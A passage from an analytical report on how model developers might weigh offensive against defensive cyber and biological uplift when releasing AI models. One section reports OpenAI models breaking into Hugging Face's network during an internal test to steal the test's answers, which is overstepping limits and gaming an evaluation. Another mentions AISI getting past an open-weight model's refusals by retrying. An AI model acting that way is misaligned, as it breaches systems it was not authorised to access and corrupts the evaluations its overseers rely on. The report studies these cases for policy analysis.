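where R is what the release turns out to be worth in the second period, and E means the average over the possibilities. Here it is 6 − 2 = 4. Option value is never negative, since people can always ignore what they learn, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk. Waiting also gives up the 2 units from the first period, so its net advantage over releasing is 2. The chapter *Quasi-option value*, from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, stresses that the rule still rests on expected values. The only change is that waiting becomes one of the choices.

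With these payoffs, a developer that simply nets benefits against harms would approve an irreversible release if the chance of a good outcome is above 50%. If the developer can wait and learn, it should require a chance above 67%.

Waiting can also do harm. If attackers get help from other models in the meantime and defenders have to manage without this one, the value of waiting might fall from 6 units to 3, which would make an irreversible release better than waiting. But a release that the developer can withdraw is still worth 8, so the danger from other models is not enough to justify an irreversible release where a reversible one is possible.

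*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay is better only if the later decision would be better informed or the action would become more worthwhile. If wide use is the only way to learn who benefits, waiting is worth just 2. If the developer can instead test the unreleased model, and the tests are right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 4, the same as releasing irreversibly. That accuracy may be hard to reach, because tests of isolated skills predict real attacks poorly.

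The option value may also be small compared with errors in the estimates. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but other questions about the forests' value mattered considerably more.

### Downloadable weights and access that can be withdrawn

Publishing a model's weights is close to the irreversible release in the example, while offering access through the developer's own servers is closer to the reversible one. Even after the developer withdraws access, though, attackers keep the exploits they have written, the files they have stolen, and any instructions they have obtained for making a pathogen.

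Suppose withdrawing access prevents a share *r* of the loss in the second period. The release is then worth 4 + 4*r*, which is better than waiting if *r* is more than half. Withdrawal might prevent that much if a model's main danger is continued help with break-ins, since defenders eventually patch the flaws that attackers already know about. It is less likely to do so if the model could give someone a complete, lasting set of instructions in one afternoon.

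*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers of openness, based on each model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its use. A developer could first offer access that it can withdraw, then publish the weights only if the early results were good. The report also notes that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a few months, which limits how long the first stage can be useful.

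*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares four release policies in a mathematical model where adversaries can find substitutes for whatever a developer withholds. The table shows social welfare for each policy under the baseline assumptions (higher is better) and how often each policy was best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get the model 1.72 years early | −1.067 | 31.3% |
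| Downloadable weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Downloadable weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Giving defenders a head start is narrowly the best policy at the baseline. Downloadable weights with safeguards are best more often overall, and their share of cases rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as the assumed benefit of having many defenders take part increases. These percentages describe the chosen range of assumptions and are not probabilities. With a wider range, safeguarded weights are best only slightly more often than controlled access (33.4% against 32.3%). If users can easily remove the safeguards, safeguarded weights become much like weights released without safeguards.

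The paper supports part of the argument that withholding a model is pointless when adversaries can get similar ones elsewhere. Faster substitution strengthens the case for releasing safeguarded weights when misuse is moderate, but it is not enough on its own to make release the better choice.

### What people can repair after an attack

Most damage from cyberattacks has been repairable. Lohn reports that many writers consider the effects of cyber operations small and reversible, but he thinks this may understate the value of the information intruders collect over time. A rival that steals a design, for example, still has that knowledge after the victim has replaced any stolen passwords.

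NotPetya is a harder case. Russian military hackers released this malware in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread around the world within hours, irreversibly scrambling victims' data. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. Even so, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. Maersk was lucky, because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the only server with an intact copy of essential network records.

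An attack on a hospital can do permanent harm even when the hospital recovers all its data. In June 2024, a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which analyzes blood tests for London hospitals. One affected hospital trust later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Lohn also warns that cyberattacks could in principle cause disasters in almost any other domain. An assessor should therefore ask what depends on a computer system, as well as whether technicians can restore it.

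A transmissible pathogen can spread before any vaccine or drug against it exists. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, but about 1.5 million people had died by that December, when Britain authorized the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. Computer worms can spread even faster than biological viruses, so the main difference between biological attacks and cyberattacks is how much people can restore afterward.

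Developing a countermeasure faster may help very little if it still arrives too late. Suppose an infection starts with ten people and doubles every five days, with nothing to slow it. It reaches about 10,000 people by day 50 and 10 million by day 100, and it runs out of people to infect before day 150. Cutting the time to a vaccine from 300 days to 150 would double the defender's speed but save almost nobody, while a vaccine on day 50 could save nearly everyone.

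Real epidemics spread more slowly as people isolate and become immune, and the COVID-19 vaccines saved many lives despite arriving late. Developing a vaccine faster therefore has some benefit, but an assessor has to estimate how many infections it would prevent rather than how many days it would save.

### Inventions that nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial, and some moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent," so nobody could put a black ball back in the urn.

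Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventive policing and global cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

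Two of his imagined cases show why the same offensive skill can do much more harm in biology. In one, five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear weapon in a year, and most cities would probably survive in such a world. In the other, the same team could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions after a single release. A test that measured only the skill and effort required would score the two cases equally.

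If 1,000 groups each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the pathogen, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%. Halving the number of groups would lower it to 39%. Bostrom expects that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction would reduce the risk by even less, perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to devastate civilization with a given technology. If one is enough, halving their number may not help.

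He recommends what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Ideally, protection arrives before the danger. If it arrives later, the delay should be as short as possible.

An AI model that equally speeds up a dangerous technology and the protection against it could shorten the gap between them. Suppose the technology would arrive in year 4 and the protection in year 10, with a 5% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is 26%. If AI halves both times, to years 2 and 5, the gap shrinks from six years to three and the risk falls to 14%. But if AI also puts the technology in more hands and doubles the annual risk, the total is 27%, about the same as without AI. If clinical trials and factory construction also delay the protection until year 9, the total rises to 52%.

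Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is skeptical of the related claim that small groups are becoming more destructive, and says he has not yet seen a data series that shows it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared the lethality of historical weapons and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This is reasonable evidence against a gradual increase, but it cannot rule out a sudden jump, and a single jump would be enough for Bostrom's argument.

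### When tiny probabilities decide the answer

Unlikely disasters can dominate an assessment even if nobody can estimate their probability. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people. The table compares two assumptions about how quickly the probability falls as attacks get larger.

| Deaths in the attack | Expected deaths if each tenfold increase is 20 times less likely | Expected deaths if it is 5 times less likely |
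|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 500 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 250 | 4,000 |
| 1 billion | 125 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,875 | 15,000 |

The largest attack adds little to the total under the first assumption, where its probability is one in 8 million, but accounts for more than half of the total under the second, where its probability is one in 125,000. An assessor could not determine from existing data which assumption is closer to the truth.

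In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman describes this as a race between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages rise. A distribution is fat-tailed when the probability of extreme events falls slowly as their severity increases. In an earlier paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argues that people who must infer the chance of a catastrophe from limited experience should often end up with a fat-tailed distribution. Under common assumptions about how people value consumption, the expected loss then has no upper limit, a result Weitzman called the Dismal Theorem.

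To get usable answers, he put a very large but finite value on the survival of civilization. In one of his examples, it would be worth giving up about 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe.

Weitzman named biotechnology, pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the other risks that might deserve the same treatment, but he considered climate change more worrying. His reassurance about biotechnology was about genetically modified crops. He argued that countless combinations of genes have already gone through natural selection, so an escaped crop is unlikely to outcompete wild plants. That argument is much less reassuring about a pathogen that someone deliberately designs to spread.

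William Nordhaus, in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), objects that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the impact is, which Nordhaus considers unrealistic. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, shows that the extreme result disappears once there is a limit on how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

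These criticisms remove the infinity but not the practical difficulty, since both totals in the table are finite and one is still eight times the other. Nordhaus's more useful point for release decisions is that policy should respond only to the part of the tail it can change. If attackers could carry out the billion-death attack just as easily with other models, withholding this one would prevent almost none of those expected deaths.

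### Permanent losses from withholding a model

Withholding a model can also cause irreversible harm. If a developer withholds a model that would have found the flaw used in an attack on a hospital, the deaths of patients in that attack can't be undone. Nor can the deaths of people who would have lived if a vaccine had arrived a month earlier. The OECD points out that delaying action on global warming avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that may be irreversible. A rule against irreversible choices doesn't help when both options are irreversible.

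Tiny probabilities of enormous harm can also count both for and against releasing a model. If a release raises the chance of a billion-death pandemic by one in a million, it adds 1,000 expected deaths. If the model would lower that chance by the same amount by helping researchers stop such a pandemic, withholding it adds just as many. An assessor can justify almost any decision by counting only one of these effects, but weighing both means comparing two probabilities that nobody can measure. Hanson similarly worries that it may be very hard to weigh extreme but unlikely scenarios favoring more control against those favoring less.

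Society also cannot pay any price to prevent every catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck argue in *Averting Catastrophes* (2014) that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when there are several to prevent. If a country were willing to pay 30% of its income to avoid each of five disasters, avoiding all five would cost up to 150% of its income. Money and staff used to control one model are also unavailable for disease surveillance or hospital security.

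Bostrom gives an example in which caution looks dangerous. He imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In this case, waiting has a high option value only if Germany waits too.

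Some people respond by setting fixed limits on catastrophic risk, which avoids estimating the whole tail but still requires judging whether a model exceeds the limit. An assessor can also compare the evidence for each effect. Hospital attacks happen every year, so an assessor can estimate how many a defensive tool might prevent. Nobody has a comparable record of engineered pandemics, so estimates of that risk should have wide error bars, and the risk should not be assumed to be zero.

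### People who lose and people who gain

A model release can do more good than harm overall and still harm people who gain nothing from it. Suppose it saves a million companies $100 each and leads to attacks that cost 100 people $500,000 each. The gains are $100 million and the losses $50 million. Each company could pay $50 to compensate the victims fully and still keep $50 of its savings, but in practice no one collects the money. Victims often can't find out whether the attacker used AI or which model it was.

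Part of this problem comes from adding up dollars. When one person loses most of their wealth, their well-being falls by more than the combined rise in well-being from many small gains of the same total value. Economists often account for this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. If everyone starts equally rich, a person who loses 90% of their wealth loses as much money as 90 people gain when each becomes 1% richer. On the logarithmic scale, it takes about 231 such gains to make up for the loss. An assessor who adds up dollars will therefore overvalue benefits spread thinly over many people.

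Even if the assessor corrects for this, the victims may never have agreed to run the risk. This objection is weaker when everyone faces a similar risk and shares in the protection, because each person can then expect to gain overall. It is stronger when large software companies get the defensive benefits first and attackers move on to schools and clinics. A transmissible pathogen would threaten almost everyone, but access to vaccines could be very unequal, as it was during the COVID-19 pandemic.

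Fairness does not always favor withholding a model. A small clinic that could have used a free model is also worse off if only large companies get access. A rule against any policy with uncompensated victims would forbid most policies, including vaccination programs with rare side effects, and would overlook the people who would have been victims without the policy.

A fund financed by the companies that benefit could replace stolen savings, but it could not compensate someone who died waiting for a blood test. Such a death is close to Sunstein's second meaning of irreversible harm, the loss of something unlike anything else. He does not treat such things as infinitely valuable, and he says that calling a harm irreversible in this sense does not determine what to do about it. An assessor can take this kind of harm into account by reporting deaths separately from financial losses, so that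 savings on software repairs do not hide them.

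## Advantages that defenders hold and when they grow

Most of the arguments so far are reasons to set *w*, the weight on defense, below 1. But defenders have some advantages that attackers can't easily copy, and AI could make those advantages more valuable. A company can read its own source code, rearrange its own network, warn others about an attack, and rewrite software to eliminate a whole class of flaws. Each of these works only under certain conditions, which many defenders don't yet meet.

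### Seeing, changing and sharing

A company that keeps its source code private can have an AI model read all of it, while an attacker sees only the finished program or how a server responds. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a model finds 60 of them with the source code but only 20 without it. If the company fixes the 60 it finds, and the attacker's discoveries are uncorrelated with the company's, an average of 40% of the flaws the attacker finds will still be unfixed. The attacker then has 8 zero-days without the source code, compared with 24 (60 × 0.4) with it.

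Access to source code gives defenders no advantage when the software is open source, because attackers can read it too. A hospital that buys its software usually lacks this advantage as well, because it can't see the code. The advantage may also be shrinking for private code. After its models broke into another company's network in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) concluded that advanced models can find and exploit new routes into real systems without the source code.

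Defenders also design the network that an intruder has to cross. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do by imposing delays and friction. For example, an attacker's AI might guess a million passwords an hour, but if a login page accepts only five attempts per account per hour, the extra speed doesn't help it break into that account. Fake passwords stored around a network also work against fast intruders. If nine out of ten stored passwords are fake and set off an alarm when used, an intruder who tries one at random has a 90% chance of being detected.

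Someone still has to respond to the alarm, and the fakes have to fool a model that may be good at spotting them. CSET calls the advantage "far from guaranteed" and adds that AI must do the defensive work reliably and that defenders must keep up with faster discovery of flaws.

An attacker who uses a new exploit also risks revealing it. Suppose each victim has a 2% chance of recognizing the attack, and the first to do so immediately warns everyone else. The attacker can then expect about 50 victims. If AI doubles the chance of recognition to 4%, the expected number falls to about 25, and many of the people spared may never have used the AI.

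In practice, warnings take time. The PaperCut attacker's agents broke into 78 organizations in the first hour, so a warning sent after that would have come too late for all of them. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies, private institutions that advise the United States on science, expect AI to help organizations share warnings by automatically combining threat information.

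A single fix that installs automatically can protect millions of users, while an attacker usually has to do some work on each victim. AI agents reduce this advantage because they can work on many victims at once. Relying on one supplier also means one failure affects all its customers, and CNAS (2025) warns defenders against centralizing their technology too much.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

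Programs written in a memory-safe language, such as Java or Rust, mostly can't contain memory errors like the one Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, because the language forbids or checks the operations that cause them. If 70 of a program's 100 flaws are memory errors, rewriting the program in such a language removes nearly all 70 without anyone having to find them. An attacker whose AI becomes ten times better at finding memory errors then gains almost nothing against that program.

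The other 30 flaws may survive the rewrite, which can also introduce new ones. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which AI systems searched real open-source programs for flaws planted by the organizers, provides some evidence about the flaws that remain. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 planted flaws in Java programs, including some that let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. An ordinary fuzzer found only 4 of these, compared with 30 of the 40 in C, which is not memory-safe. The flaws that survive a change of language may therefore be harder to find with ordinary fuzzers. But the organizers chose which flaws to plant, and the fuzzer also started with poorer inputs in Java.

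Formal verification can rule out more kinds of flaw. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must always or never do, and then proves mathematically that the code satisfies it for every possible input. Testing usually can't cover every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

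AI is unusually well suited to writing these proofs because a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, rejects any proof with a mistake. An unreliable model therefore wastes computing time but doesn't give false assurance. The need for reliability slows defenders' use of AI elsewhere, but is much less of an obstacle here.

The specification is harder to check. A proof that nobody can log in without a valid password doesn't help if an employee gives the password away. The proof also doesn't cover hardware faults, and developers have to update it when they change the code. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026) recommends formal methods for software in critical infrastructure, where the effort is easiest to justify. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that AI might let some well-equipped companies verify all their software, but says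 this is far from the reality of most companies, which depend on old systems. An assessor should therefore weigh a model's skill at proofs by how much exposed code people are likely to verify with it.

### A head start on the same model

Defenders who get a new model before attackers do can use the time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. The benefit of this differential access depends on how many they fix before attackers get the model.

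Defenders' head start usually lasts at most until someone releases a comparable model with downloadable weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that such models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

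The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The two organizations used different tests and models, so the higher figure in October doesn't mean the gap grew.

So far, six months has not been long enough to patch the flaws reported through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. More than five months after the first reports, maintainers had apparently patched well under half of those flaws.

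The table shows how much the length of the head start matters. It assumes that defenders take 90 days to find a flaw, report it and release a patch. Every 55 days after that, half of the remaining unpatched systems install the patch, which is close to the speed Verizon measured. In the last column, defenders do everything twice as fast.

| Head start | Systems still exposed when it ends | Exposed if defenders are twice as fast |
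|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 22% | 2% |
| 6 months | 32% | 3% |
| 4 months | 69% | 15% |
| 3 months | 100% | 32% |

Repairing systems twice as fast helps defenders as much as doubling their head start, and it keeps helping after the head start ends. If a rival's model shortens a six-month head start to four months, the share of systems still exposed when that head start ends more than doubles.

These figures assume that attackers can't exploit a flaw until they have a comparable model, but a weaker model can sometimes work out the flaw from the fix. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet shipped them to users. For a flaw like this, defenders lose their head start when the fix becomes public, even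 if the attacker's model is far behind. Developers could keep security fixes private until a release is ready, though this is difficult for a project that develops its code in public.

The lag also varies by skill. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of developing exploits, it scored only 54.4%, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. This pattern is fairly good for defenders, who need to find flaws but seldom need to exploit them. But the Firefox result suggests that GLM-5.3 is already good enough at exploits to be dangerous when a fix is available to study.

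One developer can't preserve defenders' head start alone if its rivals release similar models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that in August, Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By mid-October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model in cybersecurity.

A theft could end the head start even sooner. Suppose attackers have a 3% chance each month of stealing a particular model. Over six months, they would have a 17% chance of stealing it. If three companies each had such a model, the chance of at least one theft would be 42%. The company may not notice a theft, and defenders would then keep planning as if they still had the lead.

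Once a model's weights are public, its safeguards do little to restore defenders' lead. AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, by trying again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received. Attacks can also become cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the earlier closed models it came closest to matching.

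The National Academies think that restricting access may buy time, but doubt that restrictions can be comprehensive or last long. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further, interpreting a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies to mean that powerful offensive AI can no longer be kept out of the wrong hands. This overstates the case against early access, because a lead of a few months still helps when software makers can find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed in that time, as a browser company often can.

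### What two contests measured

In the 23 matches between AI teams described earlier, the defenders' lead disappeared when a defense counted as successful only if it also kept services running. The original lead was statistically significant (p = 0.019): a gap at least that large would arise about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal.

*Cybersecurity AI* presents the near-parity under the stricter conditions as evidence against the view that AI inherently favors attackers, but the sample is too small to establish parity. When services had to stay up, attackers succeeded 4.3 percentage points more often than defenders. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13.6 points in the defenders' favor to 22.3 points in the attackers' favor, so either side could have a substantial advantage.

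The scores are also a poor measure of how well the defenders resisted attack. Twelve matches were draws. In ten of the other eleven, the teams had captured equally valuable targets or none, and the team whose services were interrupted less won. The strictest measure of defense counts it as a success when the attacking agent simply fails to find a way in.

Results seemed to vary with the type of flaw. Attackers succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts on machines that could be tricked into running commands, but in none of 4 on machines where the main flaw involved database queries. The 15-minute limit may have been too short for attacks with several stages, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Researchers at Alias Robotics, which developed the agents' software, took part in the study. Repeating the experiment with 2026 models, longer matches and several hundred teams would be much more informative.

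The AI Cyber Challenge tested repair on a larger scale, but without attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven AI systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on software containing 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

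The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, for which the teams supplied 11 patches. All 11 were for Java programs and none for C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched.

A single defender would have done worse than the combined total of seven systems, and many AI-written patches were wrong. For each planted flaw, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools an input that triggered it. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's, though all of these had passed the automatic checks. Some of the rejected patches only hid the symptom, for instance by ending an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds. Another stopped a crash but made an image program draw the wrong colors along edges.

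In the contest, 84% of the winning team's patches and 79% of the runner-up's were correct, but two other teams had rates of only 32% and 23%. The winner gained much of its lead because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The challenge is good evidence that AI can write many correct patches within an hour, and newer models would probably do better. It is much weaker evidence that defenders gain more than attackers. The teams published their systems as open source, so attackers can use the parts that find flaws. The 45 minutes also exclude the time maintainers take to accept a patch and users take to install it.

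### An AI intruder at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort and connect security alerts picked up the first sign of the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The analysis separated real damage from decoy activity and took hours instead of the usual days.

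On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. The models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals for the test. It confirms that Hugging Face's staff and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity, and had already begun containing the damage, when the two companies made contact.

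AI clearly helped the defenders, but they caught the intruder fairly late. Hugging Face later published a timeline showing that the agent spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure, collecting credentials and moving through several internal systems. OpenAI says its models also reached secret information they could use to cheat on the test, so the intrusion had largely achieved its purpose before anyone stopped it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The slow step may therefore have been getting a person to respond over a weekend, which better detection alone would not fix.

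Nobody can estimate from one detected intrusion how many others AI has missed. Hugging Face also has AI specialists and computers that can run a large model, which a school district lacks. Differential access gives defenders a head start only if the developer can contain the model in the meantime, but in this incident an unreleased model helped attack a real company.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the intrusion with leading commercial models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. A developer that restricts a model without approving defenders in advance may therefore reduce defensive uplift when defenders need it most. Easy access to open-weight models also helps these defenders, so an assessor who counts the end of defenders' head start only as a gain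 for attackers overstates how much defenders lose.

### Whether technology changes the balance

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that AI will shift the balance much in either direction. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The yearly rate of war deaths shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks.

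Tabarrok suggests this is because most attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the territory it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and threatens the same people.

In the comments on Tabarrok's article, Ben Stewart replied that some inventions clearly favored one side, such as the cannons that made castles obsolete and the machine guns that helped defenders in the First World War. He also considers deaths in war a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense, because many other things affect them. Wei Dai pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen is not also a defender. Another commenter, gwern, argued that historical data can't rule out possible weapons that no normal government has had a reason to build.

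The last two objections are strong for biology but weaker for cybersecurity, where most attackers want money or information and have something to lose. Even in cybersecurity, a stable outcome doesn't prove that the technology favored neither attackers nor defenders. By Tabarrok's figures, the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or almost fivefold in total. He considers this normal for a growing economy that was moving online. But if damage stayed tolerable partly because defenders kept spending more, the record gives no reason to expect the same result without that effort.

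A commenter called finm suggested that the pace of AI could matter even if both sides speed up equally, though he wasn't sure he believed it. Suppose a company always needs two days to approve a response. That delay matters little if an attack takes three weeks, but an attack that takes an afternoon would be over before the company could respond. Equal uplift on every automated task would then help attackers, because the approval step would take as long as before.

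Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to doubt predictions that AI will permanently ruin security. It is less useful for judging the next few years, because a trend that is flat over centuries can include long periods when one side has an advantage. One commenter gives the example of the Mongols, who held an advantage for about sixty years because of their advances in logistics.

### What would bring the change about

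The National Academies expect AI to favor attackers in the near term but think it could favor defenders later. Attackers can use AI to find flaws, write exploits and deceive people in fewer, faster steps. Defenders have to coordinate alerts, repairs and responses across teams and systems, which is harder to streamline. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that AI's capabilities and uses in attack had exceeded those in defense.

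The case for a long-term defender advantage depends on how well defenders can see their own systems. Today, many organizations check their security only occasionally. The National Academies describe a future in which AI continuously looks for flaws, patches them, verifies code and watches for intruders, using a shared, constantly updated picture of the organization's systems. This advantage would be hard for attackers to copy because they have to build a similar picture from outside.

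It would also require an organization to know what it owns, and Equifax didn't know this when it overlooked an old server. A detailed picture of a network would be valuable to attackers who stole it, and the National Academies warn that AI agents connected to an organization's data create new ways to attack it. Their forecast therefore depends on a possible design that nobody has yet shown to be secure at scale.

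Better models alone may not lead companies to adopt better security. In the early years of the internet, companies neglected security partly because new features were easier to measure and demonstrate. Major incidents later led to safer programming practices, reporting requirements and cyber insurance. Nadya Bliss, one of the report's authors, argues in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) that security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives change. Her co-author Paul England says the main task is to shorten the time between the attackers' advantage and the defenders'.

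Suppose rewriting a risky component in a memory-safe language would cost a software maker $2 million. The rewrite would prevent $10 million in losses, but the company's customers bear $9 million of them, so the company leaves the component alone. A law that made the company pay a quarter of the losses would change its decision, because the rewrite would then save it $2.5 million. AI could also change the decision, without a law, if it cut the cost of the rewrite below $1 million. If AI only cut the cost to $1.5 million, the company would still need an added incentive from regulation, insurance or demanding customers.

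The National Academies also say there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks, or to track changes over time. People could therefore disagree about whether the advantage had moved. Useful signs of a shift toward defenders would be patches that reach most systems before exploits appear, fewer serious flaws left after each release, and intruders who remain in systems for hours instead of days. Tests of a new model can't measure any of these directly, so an assessor would have to collect the data from organizations that use the model.

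## Rules for combining offensive and defensive uplift in a release decision

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how fast patches will reach users or what attackers will target next. The decision therefore depends on an aggregation rule, a stated procedure for combining separate findings on offense and defense into one judgment. There are at least six candidate rules, and they can lead to different decisions from the same findings.

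### One case under six rules

Suppose tests give a model 10 points for offensive uplift and 10 for defensive uplift. The table applies each rule to this case, with further invented figures where a rule needs them. A positive result favors defenders.

| Rule | What the assessor must measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | Both effects, in the same unit | 0 |
| Subtraction after discounts | How much of each effect survives outside the test | −8.5 or 0 |
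| Fixed limit on catastrophic risk | The added chance of a catastrophe | Passes on the best estimate, fails on a high one |
| Worst-case choice | The worst plausible outcome of each option | Withhold, unless attackers could steal the model |
| Separate accounts | Who gains and who loses | +0.9 for one group, −0.9 for another |
| Credit only for delivered protection | Fixes already installed and working | −1.1 at release |

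Plain subtraction is symmetric crediting. It is the easiest rule to apply, but it needs a common unit of uplift, which nobody has.

To apply discounts, the assessor estimates how much of each score will turn into real effects. Say defensive uplift keeps 0.5 of its value because some defenders don't adopt the model, 0.6 because some repairs come too late, and 0.5 because some attacks move to other targets:

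10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5

Subtracting the 10 offensive points leaves −8.5, which looks like a strong case against release. But attackers lose some of their uplift too. If they keep 0.3 after limits on access and use, and 0.5 because defenders detect some attacks, their score becomes

10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5

and the net effect is zero again.

Under a fixed limit, the assessor ignores benefits such as cheaper repairs and asks only whether the chance of a catastrophe is too high. Suppose the developer will accept an added chance of at most 1 in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills thousands of people. The best estimate for the model is 1 in 20,000, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 1 in 5,000. The model passes only if the limit applies to the best estimate. A defense that makes the catastrophe less likely still counts, because it lowers the chance that the developer is limiting.

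A worst-case rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If each of the five discount factors could be 0.1 higher or lower, the net effect of release lies between −1.6 and +1.7. Withholding the model has a net effect of zero if nobody else gets it, so an assessor using this rule would withhold it. However, if thieves could spread the model to attackers but not defenders, withholding could have a net effect of −2.4, and the assessor would release the model instead. The assessor doesn't have to estimate probabilities, but the decision can depend on whether they considered theft.

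Counting gains and losses separately for each group shows who gains and who loses when the net effect is zero. Software companies and their customers might receive 1.2 of the 1.5 defensive points and suffer 0.3 of the offensive ones, while schools and clinics receive 0.3 and suffer 1.2. The separate counts show where help would do the most good, but someone still has to decide how large a loss to one group is acceptable.

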